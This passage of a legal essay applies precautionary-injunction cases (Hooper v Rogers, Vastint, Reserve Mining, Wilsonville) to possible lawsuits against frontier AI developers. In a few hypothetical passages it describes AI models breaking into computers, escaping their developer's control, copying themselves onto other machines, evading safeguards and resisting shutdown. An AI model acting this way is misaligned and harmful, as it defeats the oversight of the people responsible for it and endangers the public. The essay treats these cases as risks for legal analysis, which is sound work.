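Missouri made much the same claims in 1901 and 1906, but the judges had to assume they were true the first time, and Missouri had to prove them the second. Likewise, a judge who allows a suit over a future AI catastrophe to proceed is deciding that the plaintiff has described a danger which, if real, a court could do something about, not that the catastrophe is likely.

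Getting past a motion to dismiss is still valuable in a modern American lawsuit, because the plaintiff can then usually demand relevant documents from the defendant and question its staff under oath. Missouri's scientists could take their own samples from a river, but outsiders cannot examine an unreleased AI model in the same way, and the developer holds most of the test results. A plaintiff may therefore need the lawsuit to find the evidence. The Wisconsin majority in *Krueger* required the landowners to set out nearly certain harm in their complaint, a rule that would have kept such a plaintiff from seeing those results.

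But the plaintiff's victory does not stop the defendant while the case continues. Missouri won its first ruling, and the sewage was still flowing five years later. An AI company could train and release several generations of models in that time. A plaintiff who wants to halt the work sooner needs a preliminary injunction, and cannot get one on the complaint's allegations alone if the defendant disputes them.

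### The English test after Fletcher

English judges kept Pearson's concern about suing too early but loosened his wording. In *Attorney-General v Nottingham Corporation* (1904), a public nuisance case about a smallpox hospital, the judge apparently did not use the word "imminent". A barrister in *Hooper* relied on the omission, and his opponent replied that nobody in the Nottingham case had disputed imminence. The case has lasted better as authority for the principle that a court should hold back if it could still do complete justice once the nuisance had begun.

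In *Graigola Merthyr Co Ltd v Swansea Corporation* (1928), a mine owner feared that a neighbour would refill a reservoir and flood the mine. The court said it would act at once on sufficient evidence that injury would follow, and called this "protective justice". It also repeated an older phrase, "extreme probability of irreparable injury", which is nearly as strict as the American "necessarily result" test.

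*Hooper v Rogers* (reported in 1975) made the test more flexible. In December 1971 Rogers had a bulldozer cut into a steep hillside in Cornwall to deepen a track, which came within about 80 feet of Hooper's farmhouse. A surveyor watched the bank erode over the next eighteen months. He predicted that the soil would keep slipping, the trees above would fall, and the house would eventually lose its support and collapse, but he could not say when. The trial judge found "a real probability, not just a possibility" of damage.

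Rogers argued that the collapse was neither certain nor imminent. He relied on an 1834 judgment by Lord Brougham, the English judge whom the Kentucky court had followed in the powder house case. Lord Justice Russell, whose opinion Uniper reprints in full, answered that "imminent" meant only that the plaintiff must not ask for the order prematurely. Nobody had suggested any way to save the house except restoring the hillside, so the request was not premature, even if the house might stand for years. He added that there is no "absolute standard" for how probable the injury must be, and that a court should aim to do justice between the parties in all the circumstances.

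Hooper did not get an injunction. But unlike the judge in *Rutter*, English judges could award money instead, even before any harm had occurred, under a statute of 1858. The trial judge awarded Hooper £750, the most his court could give, towards the cost of refilling the track to prevent the damage, rather than for the value of the house. Money would be much less useful to someone who feared an AI catastrophe, because no plaintiff could use it to make another company's model safe.

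Later judges were stricter. In *Lloyd v Symonds* (1998), about noise from dog-breeding kennels, Lord Justice Chadwick required a "strong probability" that the defendants would do something causing irreparable harm. In *Islington v Elliott* (2012), a householder feared that the roots of the council's neighbouring trees would undermine her foundations. *Quia timet injunction*, in Litigation Letter, reports that she first wrote to the council in May 2004 and sued in March 2009. After the council removed the trees, the two sides disputed who should pay for the lawsuit, and the Court of Appeal sided with the council. Lord Justice Patten said that the risk of actual damage must be "both imminent and real", especially when a plaintiff wants a permanent order. According to a commentary on the legal news site JD Supra, the decision is a strong sign that such suits may be a poor way to prevent harm.

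### How English courts now combine likelihood and gravity

Mr Justice Marcus Smith pulled these decisions together in *Vastint Leeds Bv v Persons Unknown* (2018). A developer wanted to keep trespassers off a former brewery in Leeds, where some buildings were unstable and contained asbestos. He set out a test with two stages:

1. Is there a strong probability that the defendant will breach the plaintiff's rights unless the court intervenes?
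2. If so, would the harm be so grave and irreparable that an immediate injunction at that point, followed by damages, would not be an adequate remedy?

People with caravans had got onto the property four times, so the judge found the first stage satisfied: there was a strong probability that they would return, although he could not say when. No illegal raves had taken place there, but people had held or tried to hold them at a sister company's property in London. "With some hesitation", he found a strong probability of raves too. There was too little evidence that people would dump rubbish. At the second stage, he took account of the risk that somebody would be injured or killed. He granted an order against caravan dwellers and ravers only, and refused to ban everyone without written permission, because an injunction should be no wider than the threat requires.

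The rave finding suggests that the "strong probability" standard is less demanding in practice than it sounds. But nobody appeared in court to oppose the developer, and a well-funded AI company would contest such evidence at length.

On a literal reading of the two stages, graver harm does not reduce the probability that the plaintiff must prove. Other authorities give gravity more influence. Gee's textbook, which the judge quoted, says that the graver the likely consequences, the less willing a court will be to call a claim premature, provided there is "at least some real risk". On this limited sliding scale, gravity can justify acting earlier but cannot make up for a lack of real evidence of danger. Other recent English decisions require a "sufficiently real and imminent risk" that the defendant will commit a legal wrong, a wording that Landmark Chambers, a set of barristers, lists next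 to the *Vastint* test. None of these cases, which concerned kennels, tree roots and caravans, involved a harm that was both very improbable and enormous.

*Vastint* might also help an AI plaintiff because the judge required a strong probability of trespass, not of death. Trespass is a legal wrong even when it does no damage, so once he had found that trespass was likely, he could consider the much smaller chance of a death at the second stage. A nuisance plaintiff usually can't do this, because the activity is wrongful only if it causes harm. A plaintiff suing over frontier AI might therefore do better to prove that a model will probably commit some smaller wrong, such as breaking into other people's computers, and then argue that one of those break-ins could lead to a disaster. The plaintiff would still need to show that the developer is legally responsible for what the model does, and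 the order might cover only the break-ins.

The judge also said that a defendant's own statements are among the best evidence of what it intends to do. AI companies announce plans to build more capable models, so a plaintiff could easily use those statements to prove that they intend to build the models, but not that they intend to harm anyone.

### When a second suit would come too late

Permission to sue again was more useful to Fletcher than to Missouri. If the heap had leaked, Fletcher could have returned to court, and the judge could have ordered the defendants to stop the leak before it ruined his business. Missouri had already watched the canal for several years, but typhoid germs were invisible and the experts still disagreed about whether the canal was killing people. If it was, a later lawsuit could not help those who had already died.

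Some harms from AI would come with a warning. If a developer's system broke into a company's network and the developer shut it down, opponents could return to court with new evidence. Other harms might not leave time for a second suit. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set in training), anyone can copy them and no court can get them all back. A system that escaped its developer's control and copied itself onto other people's machines would be similarly hard to recall. In either case, the developer could no longer do what an injunction ordered.

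Pearson's reasoning could allow a suit by a plaintiff in that position, because he was concerned with people who would be unable to protect themselves later. Russell's reading of "imminent" helps the plaintiff more, because the plaintiff would need to show only that the last good opportunity to prevent the catastrophe is close, even if the catastrophe itself is not. That opportunity might come the day before a release, or earlier if the developer's own staff could lose control of the model during testing. A judge who thought a suit premature when training began might no longer think so a week before the weights went online.

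The plaintiff would still have to prove that the danger is real. Hooper's surveyor had seen the soil moving, and without that evidence the house's vulnerability would not have helped. If plaintiffs only had to say that a disaster would be irreversible, they could stop almost any new technology by describing a bad enough outcome.

A developer's promises may also persuade a judge to wait. In *Lemos v Kennedy Leigh* (1961), which the barristers discussed in *Hooper*, the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that a danger that might arise in three years was not imminent enough, even though there was a definite risk if nobody acted. The defendant had promised to take every possible precaution. An AI company could make a similar promise, such as to notify the plaintiff before each release, early enough for the plaintiff to go back to court. That would preserve the chance of a second suit if the danger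 came from releasing the model, but not if it came from training or testing it inside the company.

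## Fibres of unknown danger in drinking water: Reserve Mining v. EPA (1975)

In the 1970s the United States won an order against Reserve Mining's dumping of waste, even though it could not prove that the waste was making anyone ill. Missouri had lost its 1906 case over Chicago's sewage for lack of such proof. The judges in Reserve Mining's case based their order on pollution statutes rather than the common law of nuisance, and they gave the company time to put the waste somewhere else.

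### Mining waste in Lake Superior

The Reserve Mining Company dug taconite, a low-grade iron ore, in northern Minnesota and sent it by rail to a plant at Silver Bay, on Lake Superior. Workers there crushed the ore, removed the iron with magnets and flushed the remainder, called tailings, into the lake. The plant discharged about 67,000 tons of tailings a day, according to the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975). The state had granted a permit in 1947 because the company predicted the tailings would sink into a trough 900 feet deep and stay there.

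The plant opened in 1955 and came to employ about 3,000 people. It produced 12 per cent of the nation's iron ore, according to Resources' *Compromise on Taconite*.

The federal government sued in February 1972, and Minnesota, Wisconsin, Michigan and several environmental groups joined it. Their main claims about the water relied on two federal statutes. The Refuse Act of 1899 prohibited dumping refuse in navigable waters without a permit. The Federal Water Pollution Control Act allowed the government to sue over pollution that breached a state's water standards and was "endangering the health or welfare of persons". Minnesota alleged breaches of its air pollution rules. The plaintiffs also argued that the discharges were a public nuisance under federal and state common law.

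In June 1973 the plaintiffs added a more alarming claim, that the tailings and the plant's dust contained fibres practically identical to amosite, a form of asbestos, and that people were drinking and breathing them. About 200,000 people got their water from that part of the lake. Samples taken on a single day in August 1973 from the public supply at Duluth, the largest city affected, averaged 12.5 million fibres per litre. The air in Silver Bay averaged 0.0626 fibres per cubic centimetre, more than in St. Paul but about an eightieth of the legal limit for workplaces.

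These numbers were very rough. Dr Arnold Brown, a Mayo Clinic pathologist whom the trial judge had appointed as a neutral expert, thought the counts could be nine times too high or nine times too low. Many of the fibres also came from other minerals. Based on figures from the plaintiffs' own mineralogist, only about 4 per cent of the fibres in Duluth's tap water matched amosite.

### The order to close the plant at once

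The trial took 139 days, and more than 100 witnesses testified. In *United States v. Reserve Mining Company* (1974), decided on 20 April, Judge Miles Lord of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the discharges to stop immediately, which meant closing the plant. He upheld both statutory and nuisance claims and found that the discharges "substantially" endangered people's health.

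Lord admitted that nobody knew enough to say how large the risk was. Asbestos diseases generally take 15 to 20 years to appear, so he expected no real answer for another 10 to 20 years. By then people would have been drinking the fibres for decades, and a second lawsuit could not undo that. He refused to let the people of Duluth go on consuming a known human carcinogen so that the people of Silver Bay could keep their jobs. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), when the company pressed him about jobs, he replied that its workers could build the new facilities.

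Lord might have been more patient if Reserve had been more candid. Reserve had insisted that its only alternative was a pipe to the bottom of the lake, although Armco Steel, one of its two owners, had already rejected the pipe as unworkable. The owners also had plans for disposal on land, but had not produced them even after Lord ordered them to. The plant was making about $60,000 a day in profit, and Lord found that the companies could afford to spend at least $180 million to $200 million on changes.

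### The appeals court suspends the order

Two days later, three Eighth Circuit judges suspended Lord's order. On 4 June, in *Reserve Mining Company v. United States* (1974), they extended the stay for 70 days on condition that Reserve promptly prepare a plan to end the discharges.

Judge Bright, who wrote the opinion, explained that the court knew neither how many fibres people were taking in nor how many they could take in safely, so the risk might be negligible or significant. He wrote that "unknowns may not be substituted for proof" of a demonstrable hazard. Lord had resolved every doubt in favour of health, which Bright considered a policy choice for a legislature.

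Bright did not think the dumping should continue for long, though. He expected the plaintiffs to win on pollution even if they lost on health, and he called the original decision to allow the dumping a "monumental environmental mistake".

Minnesota asked the Supreme Court to lift the stay, and the Court refused. Minnesota and the federal government asked again that autumn. The Court refused again, but four justices said the plaintiffs could renew the request if the appeals court had not ruled by the end of January 1975 (*Minnesota v. Reserve Min. Co*, 1974).

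### What the scientists could and could not establish

Five judges of the Eighth Circuit heard the full appeal in December 1974 and ruled unanimously on 14 March 1975. Bright wrote for the court again.

The evidence was stronger for the air than for the water. Workers who had inhaled asbestos had died of lung cancer at five to eight times the expected rate. Mesothelioma, a rare and especially deadly cancer, had also occurred in people with much less exposure. In a London study of 76 cases, 45 of the victims had never worked with asbestos. Of those 45, nine had lived with an asbestos worker and 11 had lived within half a mile of an asbestos plant. But nobody had measured how much asbestos these people had breathed, so their exposure could not be compared with that of Silver Bay's residents.

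No study had followed people who drank asbestos fibres. But asbestos workers died of gastrointestinal cancer two to three times as often as expected, perhaps because they coughed up fibres and swallowed them. Dr William Nicholson, a witness for the plaintiffs, estimated that a Duluth resident swallowed about two-thirds as many fibres in 18 years as an asbestos worker did in four. He had assumed twice the concentration that Lord found in the water, so the corrected fraction would be about a third. An expert for Reserve, using other assumptions, calculated that people would have to drink water containing several hundred million fibres per litre for 60 years to match a worker's exposure.

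Lord had tried to get direct evidence by commissioning a study of human tissue. Scientists used electron microscopes to examine samples from people who had recently died and had drunk Duluth's water for at least 15 years, and compared them with samples from Houston, where the water contained no asbestos. They found virtually no fibres in the Duluth samples that they could trace to Reserve.

Before the results arrived, Dr Irving Selikoff, the plaintiffs' chief medical witness, had called the study's design sound and said that if the tissues contained no appreciable quantity of asbestos, he would risk a professional opinion that there was no danger so far. Afterwards the plaintiffs argued that the samples were so tiny that the scientists could have missed the fibres. This criticism was reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if they had made it before seeing the results. The judges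 decided that the study counted against the plaintiffs, especially on whether there was an emergency, but did not prove the water safe.

Cancer statistics did not help the plaintiffs either. Duluth had an excess of rectal cancer in the late 1960s, which a government statistician attributed to chance, and a second study, covering 1969 to 1972, found no excess of gastrointestinal cancer. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the judges accepted that asbestos cancers take at least 20 years to develop, and the plant had been running for only 17 years in 1972.

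The court concluded that it could not call harm more likely than not. It could not even forecast that cancer rates would rise.

### Danger without probable harm

The plaintiffs won anyway, because the Water Pollution Control Act did not require probable harm. The 1972 amendments to the Act gave the government emergency powers against pollution that presented an "imminent and substantial endangerment". The judges inferred that the word "endangering", which had no such qualifiers in the older version that governed this lawsuit, covered lesser risks. They read it as precautionary, so potential harm was enough.

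The evidence came from Dr Brown, who testified that as a scientist he could not predict that anyone in Duluth or Silver Bay would get cancer, but as a physician he could not accept "with equanimity" that people were taking in a known human carcinogen when nobody knew the safe level. The court adopted this distinction and held that a "reasonable medical concern", based on an "acceptable but unproved" theory, justified an order.

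Nobody could quantify the chance that the fibres would kill anyone, but the plaintiffs had proved that a risk existed and that serious harm would follow if the theory turned out to be right.

### Time to move the waste

The appeals judges agreed with Lord that the pollution had to end, but held that he had abused his discretion by closing the plant immediately. They could not tell from the word "substantially" how probable or how severe the harm was, and they thought a judge needed to know both to choose a remedy. They contrasted "unpredictable health effects" with the "clearly predictable" consequences of a shutdown. The steelworkers' union had argued that long unemployment might damage people's health more surely than the water would, and the judges thought this argument had some merit.

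This comparison tends to favour defendants, since it is easier to count jobs than future cancers. The judges were also patient because Reserve now offered to spend $243 million on moving its tailings to a site inland and cleaning up its air emissions. Lord's pressure probably helped prompt that offer, since for much of the trial the company had denied that disposal on land was feasible.

The court replaced the shutdown with a graduated order:

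- Reserve had to start reducing its air emissions immediately, because they were the greater hazard, and bring the fibre count down to the level of a city such as St. Paul.
- It could continue putting tailings in the lake for a reasonable time while Minnesota considered the site and the company built it. The judges suggested that the state should decide within a year of the final appeal ruling.
- If the state and the company could not agree on a site, Reserve would have a year after the state's final refusal to phase out the plant.
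- Filtered water had to remain available to the affected communities, and either side could ask for a new timetable if significant new evidence emerged about the hazard.

Interim protection was limited. Only one of the six communities entitled to federal help with filtering was proceeding to filter its whole water supply. The others relied on filters in public eating places and a few fire halls.

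Lord called the parties to a hearing the day after the ruling and suggested that Reserve could now dump for another seven to ten years. In January 1976 the appeals court removed him from the case for bias and deliberate disregard of its ruling, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Lord* (1976). In October the court upheld a deadline of 7 July 1977 for ending the dumping unless the parties settled their dispute over the site, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976). A Minnesota court backed Reserve's preferred site early in 1977. Construction was expected to last until 1980, according to Resources' *Last Milepost in the Taconite Case*.

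The dumping ended in 1980, six years after Lord ordered it to stop and five years after the appeals court gave Reserve more time. At the old rate, about 120 million tons would have gone into the lake during those five years. Lord's prediction was too pessimistic, but Reserve had told the appeals judges that it could finish within three years of getting approval.

### Ethyl Corp. v. EPA and the trade-off between risk and harm

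A dispute over leaded petrol produced a fuller account of what "endanger" means. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. Ethyl Corporation and other companies challenged the rules in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

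In January 1975 two of the three panel judges sided with the companies. They reasoned that the only convincing proof of potential harm is harm that has already happened. Judge J. Skelly Wright dissented, arguing that risk (the chance of harm) and harm (its severity) have a "reciprocal relationship", so a judge cannot decide whether a risk is significant without knowing what the harm would be. He thought the low probability the EPA had shown was enough because the consequences could be dire.

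In *Reserve Mining*, the Eighth Circuit boldly relied on Wright's dissent from a D.C. Circuit panel's decision. Three days later the full D.C. Circuit set that decision aside, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975). In March 1976 the full court upheld the rules in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Wright wrote for the majority that a smaller chance of a greater harm can endanger the public just as a greater chance of a smaller harm can. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) points out that the vote was close and the two sides were far apart.

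Wright's approach has limits that a plaintiff might be tempted to skip. He required more than a remote possibility, however terrible the outcome. He also wanted judges to assess the chance and the severity separately before combining them, so that a frightening outcome could not stand in for evidence that it might happen. (In 1981 a concurring judge in the Illinois chemical waste case would favour a similar sliding scale for nuisance.)

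### Why "endangering" gives judges more room than nuisance

A plaintiff who sues before a nuisance occurs must show that an unreasonable interference is coming. Under a statute that prohibits endangering health, creating the danger is itself the breach, even if no one has fallen ill yet. The Eighth Circuit drew this distinction in a footnote, observing that in most common-law nuisance cases about health, the plaintiff must establish present harm or at least an immediate threat of it. It cited *Missouri v. Illinois* as one example, but also cited decisions that pointed the other way. Commissioner Roy's theory in the Missouri powder case, that danger is a present nuisance, would narrow the gap between the common law and the statute, though Roy was writing about a factory that had already exploded several times.

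The statute also resolved Bright's earlier complaint about Lord. If resolving doubts in favour of health is a decision for legislators, Congress had partly made that decision by choosing the word "endangering", and the judges were carrying it out. The judges in *Ethyl* had even less to decide, because an expert agency had already assessed the risk. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), they owed the agency's reading of the statute substantial deference. A judge in a nuisance suit has neither a legislature's choice nor an agency's assessment to rely on.

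The Eighth Circuit largely avoided the nuisance claims. It rejected the federal nuisance claim over air pollution because the plaintiffs had not shown that the dust threatened anyone's health in another state. For the water, it called reliance on federal nuisance law unnecessary and "unwise", since the statutes were enough. It described the air emissions as a public nuisance under Minnesota law, but only because a state statute classed any breach of the pollution rules as one. *Reserve Mining* is therefore not authority for the probability standard in common-law nuisance, which the judges chose not to decide.

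### What an AI plaintiff could take from the case

*Reserve Mining* is still useful to someone who fears a catastrophe from frontier AI, because the judges made a large company change its business when nobody could say how probable the harm was. In evaluating the contested science, they were persuaded more by the concern of Brown, who worked for neither side, than by the plaintiffs' calculations. A neutral expert with full access to a developer's models and test results might be similarly influential.

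The tissue study shows that agreeing beforehand on what a test can detect is risky for both sides. If a plaintiff's expert agrees that a test would reveal a dangerous capability, and the test then finds none, the plaintiff will have trouble dismissing the result.

But the fibres were already in the water. Everyone agreed that Reserve was discharging waste, and studies of asbestos workers showed that similar fibres could kill people at high doses, so the main uncertainty was whether much lower doses could too. An AI model that a company has not yet trained exposes nobody, and experts have no past AI catastrophe to extrapolate from. The plaintiff would be asking the judge to accept a prediction that people will be exposed, as well as a theory of how that exposure would harm them.

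The plaintiff would also need a statute like the one in *Reserve Mining*. If a legislature prohibited AI systems that endanger the public, Bright's reasoning would apply naturally. Without such a law, the plaintiff would have to meet the stricter standards of common-law nuisance.

The graduated order is easier to borrow, and judges could attach similar conditions to AI development. It suited Reserve because the danger from asbestos builds up over years of exposure, so a few more years added to the risk gradually. But an AI catastrophe might happen all at once, during the period the judge had allowed for making the system safe. A judge could reduce that danger by requiring the most urgent precautions immediately, as the order on air emissions did.

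Reserve's engineers also knew how to dispose of its waste rock on land. If an AI developer has no proven way to make a more capable model safe, extra time may not produce one, and the judge would eventually have to choose between lifting the order and stopping the work. The Eighth Circuit provided for that situation by requiring the plant to close if nobody could agree on a disposal site.

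## A chemical waste site ordered closed: Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services (1981)

The village of Wilsonville sued to close a chemical landfill that the state had licensed, and it won at trial in 1978. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services, Inc.* (1981), in an opinion by Justice Clark. The Illinois judges had to decide how likely a common-law nuisance must be before a court will enjoin it, a question the *Reserve Mining* judges had left open. The case is the main American authority for the sliding scale, although the majority never adopted it.

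### The landfill above the coal mine

SCA Services owned the landfill and its subsidiary Earthline ran it, according to the magazine Illinois Issues (1981). The site covered 130 acres, 90 of them inside the village. From November 1976, Earthline buried industrial chemicals there in trenches about 15 feet deep. The chemicals included cyanide, arsenic, mercury, asbestos, pesticides and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic chemicals once used in electrical equipment. Much of the waste had come from Dittmer, Missouri, where illegal dumping had killed all the vegetation for a square mile.

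About 95 per cent of the waste was in 55-gallon steel drums. The company admitted that the drums would eventually decay, and relied on the dense soil to hold the chemicals. But the whole site lay above a coal mine, 312 feet down, that had closed in 1954. The miners had taken out about half the coal and left the rest as pillars to support the ground. If the pillars failed, the surface would sink and crack.

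Wilsonville bought its water from another town but had 73 wells, including one that supplied drinking water. Groundwater from the site flowed south, away from the village, towards farmland where livestock drank from springs.

The village sued in April 1977, and the county, its farm bureau and the state's attorney general soon brought claims too. The trial took 104 days. In August 1978 the judge found that the landfill was both a private and a public nuisance. He ordered the company to stop operating it, dig up all the toxic waste and contaminated soil, and restore the land.

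### Cracks, leaks and explosions

Both sides expected the ground to sink. The company's experts said any cracks would be shallow and soon close, and that engineers could repair them. Nolan Augenbaugh, who chaired the mining engineering department at the University of Missouri at Rolla, thought the cracks would act like open pipes, letting water into the trenches. The water would then carry chemicals into the groundwater or fill the trenches until they overflowed, which the witnesses called the "bathtub effect".

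In June 1977 Augenbaugh photographed cracks in a wheat field about half a mile from the landfill. Nine months later he returned with a backhoe and dug a trench eight feet deep across them. One crack was still open and ran the whole depth of the trench. Water began seeping in about four feet down, and green dye he poured into a crack ten feet away reached the trench within 25 minutes.

More evidence came from the old mine, where miners had left a heap of spoil. Over about fifty years, chemicals from the heap had reached every monitoring well on the site's perimeter, between 200 and 950 feet away, which the company did not dispute. This was better evidence than Missouri's barrels of bacteria because it showed what had passed through that particular soil over decades.

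The soil was also leakier than the company had predicted. After the landfill opened, the state's environmental agency suggested that water should pass through the soil at such sites no faster than a hundred-millionth of a centimetre per second, or about three millimetres a year. A geologist who testified for the company got results 10 to 700 times higher than that limit. At the top of that range, water would move more than two metres a year, and the trenches had only 10 to 15 feet (3 to 4.6 metres) of dense soil beneath them.

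The evidence about explosions was weaker. Arthur Zahalsky, a biochemist, testified that if air reached the buried chemicals, as he believed it could, they were likely to cause fires, explosions or poisonous gases. He could not say when this would happen or how bad it would be. When the company's lawyers challenged him to write out the chemical formula, he said that nobody could. He did describe how an accident might happen in one trench, where degreasers would react with phenol waste and set off paint sludge, and the burning paint would ignite the PCBs. A second chemist agreed that such an accident was entirely possible, and both conceded that it was not certain. Raymond Harbison, a toxicologist on the company's side, called it impossible because the site would confine the waste completely. But he also said, wrongly, that there was no groundwater under the site to contaminate.

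The Illinois Supreme Court called the opinions of the plaintiffs' experts "at least as plausible" as the opposing ones, without deciding which were right. In *Missouri v. Illinois*, the plaintiff had lost because the scientific evidence was evenly balanced. Wilsonville won because the trial judge had believed its witnesses, and an appeal court overturns such findings only if they go against the manifest weight of the evidence. A plaintiff suing over frontier AI, where experts also disagree sharply, would therefore need to persuade the trial judge. The same deference would protect the developer if it won at trial.

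### What "highly probable" meant

The company argued that a court could act only on a "dangerous probability" of injury, and that the appeals court had considered how bad an accident would be but not how likely it was. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed with the company about the law but thought the evidence met the standard. It quoted a textbook by William Prosser, a leading tort scholar, who wrote that a court may stop an activity that is "highly probable" to lead to a nuisance but may refuse if the possibility is "uncertain or contingent".

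The court then applied the test rather loosely. In its central sentence, it said that the site would very probably be a nuisance if the chemicals escaped, which hardly anyone would deny. On the harder question of whether they would escape, the court said only that several experts had "positively attested" to it. That was true of Augenbaugh on subsidence but not of the two chemists on explosions. The appeals court had been franker and called the evidence that chemicals would migrate out of the landfill "at best, uncertain".

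The finding of high probability is still defensible. The plaintiffs described several routes to disaster and needed only one of them. If there are four independent routes, each with a 30 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is about 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴). The company also meant to leave the waste there for ever, so even a site that was unlikely to fail in any given year could be very likely to fail eventually. At 2 per cent a year, the chance of an escape within a century is about 87 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, and the judges did no such arithmetic.

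That also explains why the court did not apply the imminence requirement strictly. A federal mining engineer testified that subsidence normally appears about 40 years after a mine closes, which for this mine would have been about 1994. The court noted that the ground had started sinking early and described the threat to public health as imminent without saying when anyone would be hurt.

The landfill was also already causing trouble. Residents testified that its dust and smells gave them headaches, nausea and burning eyes, and trucks had sometimes spilled toxic liquid on the main street. On appeal the company did not dispute that this was a present interference with people's property. The court said the dust and smells alone would not justify closing the site, but it weighed them with everything else and said only the damage, not the nuisance, lay in the future. This makes *Wilsonville* a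 weaker precedent for a plaintiff who can't point to an existing nuisance.

### Why the permits did not protect the company

SCA had the state permits it needed to develop and operate the site, along with a separate permit for each type of waste. By the first day of the trial, it had 185 of these waste permits. The court gave the permits no weight because the state agency had relied on information from the company, some of which the trial showed to be wrong, including the claim that any subsidence would be negligible.

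The EPA had also sent a team to inspect the landfill, and the team reported favourably. But the team took no soil or water samples of its own and used the same data as the company. It thought the monitoring wells could detect any contamination, although two of them were 650 feet apart and nobody had yet tested samples from the wells for cyanide.

An AI developer might similarly rely on a regulator's approval, or on a favourable report from an outside evaluator. If the approval depended on the developer's own test results, and documents produced in the lawsuit showed that those results were wrong, a court could disregard the approval for the same reason. A court would find it harder to disregard approval from an agency that had done its own examination of the model.

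The company also argued that its neighbours should have challenged the permits before the state's Pollution Control Board. The court replied that the neighbours wanted to stop a nuisance, which was a matter for a court, and were not asking anyone to review the permits. The appeals judges had admitted to being "painfully aware of the lack of expertise in courts" on such technical questions, but they did not defer to the agencies, because Illinois statutes gave courts and agencies overlapping powers against pollution.

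In June 1981 SCA asked for a rehearing, relying on a recent US Supreme Court decision about sewage from Milwaukee. It held that federal water pollution law had displaced the federal common law of nuisance. According to Illinois Issues, the state's attorney general, Tyrone Fahner, said the argument had no merit. His view was sound, because Wilsonville had sued under state law.

### The need for the landfill and the danger of digging it up

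Witnesses called Wilsonville the best available site for chemical waste in the St. Louis area, and said that without such landfills people would dump waste in rivers and along roads. The trial judge had written that he would "not balance public benefit or public inconvenience against the individual right". The appeals court accepted that he had not balanced them, but excused this because the possible harm was so serious. The Supreme Court said that he had in fact weighed the landfill's usefulness, but had given more weight to the residents' right to use their property safely.

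SCA cited *Harrison v. Indiana Auto Shredders* (1975), in which a federal appeals court let a noisy, dusty car shredder in Indianapolis keep operating while its owner reduced the nuisance. The Illinois judges distinguished that case because the shredder had not posed an imminent danger to public health. They also thought that SCA had behaved unfairly. The village was there before the landfill, and there was evidence that SCA's representatives had told the village board the company would bury nothing toxic there.

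The EPA asked the court to reconsider the order to dig up the waste. It warned that heavy machinery could break the drums and cause fires, explosions or poisonous gas, and suggested sealing the trenches with a watertight cap and pumping out any contaminated water. The court found it "ironic" that the EPA was warning of some of the same dangers that the plaintiffs had given as reasons to close the site. This was a weak answer, because those dangers were also a reason not to move the waste. The court argued more convincingly that neither a cap nor pumps would stop the ground from sinking, so leaving the waste there meant accepting the risk indefinitely, while removing it was dangerous for a limited time.

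### Section 933 and Justice Ryan's concurrence

The idea of a sliding scale came into the case from section 933 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which covers injunctions against threatened torts of every kind. Under its commentary, judges should consider the seriousness and imminence of a threat together. The more serious the harm, "the less justification there is for taking the chances" involved in calling it too remote. "Imminence" here covers both how soon a harm would come and how likely it is, and the commentary does not specify a minimum probability.

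The appeals court had relied heavily on this passage. It thought the evidence showed a reasonable likelihood that chemicals would escape at some point, and held that this was enough because the result could be catastrophic. It added that so severe a danger did not need to be imminent. The Supreme Court upheld the same order, but it cited section 933 for the company's "dangerous probability" standard and found the harm highly probable.

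Justice Ryan agreed with the result but wrote separately. According to LexPlug's *The Village of Wilsonville et al. v. SCA Services, Inc*, he thought the probability that a plaintiff has to prove should fall as the severity of the harm rises. A good argument for his view is that if a court may never act until disaster is highly probable, the owner of a catastrophically dangerous business can keep operating until its neighbours are nearly certain to suffer.

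The *holding* of *Wilsonville* (the part that binds lower courts in Illinois) is that a court may close a licensed business if a substantial injury is highly probable. The sliding scale was the view of Ryan and the appeals court, and it does not bind anyone. A plaintiff's lawyer could point out that the majority did not reject the scale. The majority found a high probability of injury, so it did not need to decide whether a lower probability would be enough. Scholars have since proposed extending the scale to small chances of enormous harms.

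### How later courts have used the case

In *Whipple v. Village of North Utica* (2017), farmers and residents tried to stop a frac sand mine. According to the opinion, the mining company owned about 497 acres, and the plaintiffs' land was next to its property or within half a mile of it. The appeals court used the "highly probable" standard from *Wilsonville* and let the nuisance claim over noise, lights, dust and traffic go forward. A year later, the Wisconsin majority in *Krueger* threw out a similar claim.

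Plaintiffs can also lose under this standard. According to the legal research service Midpage, the Illinois Appellate Court required a high probability of nuisance in *Helping Others Maintain Environmental Standards v. Bos* (2010) and held that speculative claims were not enough. An Illinois plaintiff who asked a court to act on a small chance of catastrophe would probably have to persuade the state's Supreme Court to adopt Ryan's view.

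Courts elsewhere have adopted less of the case's reasoning. West Virginia's highest court cited *Wilsonville* in 1985 as an example of a successful nuisance suit against a hazardous waste operator. But in *Duff v. Morgantown Energy Associates* (1992), it required plaintiffs to prove by conclusive evidence that the danger was imminent. Iowa's Supreme Court was similarly strict in *Simpson*, the hog case.

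### Chemical waste and frontier AI

Everyone at Wilsonville accepted that cyanide and arsenic can kill people, but the parties disputed whether the chemicals would escape. Augenbaugh could explain to the judge how the mine's pillars would fail, the soil would crack, and water would carry the chemicals away. A plaintiff who fears a loss of control over an AI model would have to explain a longer and less familiar chain of events. The model might have to evade its developer's safeguards, copy itself to other computers, resist attempts to shut it down, and then do something deadly. Since all of these steps have to happen, the whole chain is less likely than any single step.

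The plaintiff could still describe several independent chains, as the village did, and add up the risk over many years of development. But a judge might consider only the model that the developer is about to train or release, which a newer one may replace after a year or two. The village could count the risk over centuries because the same drums would remain there.

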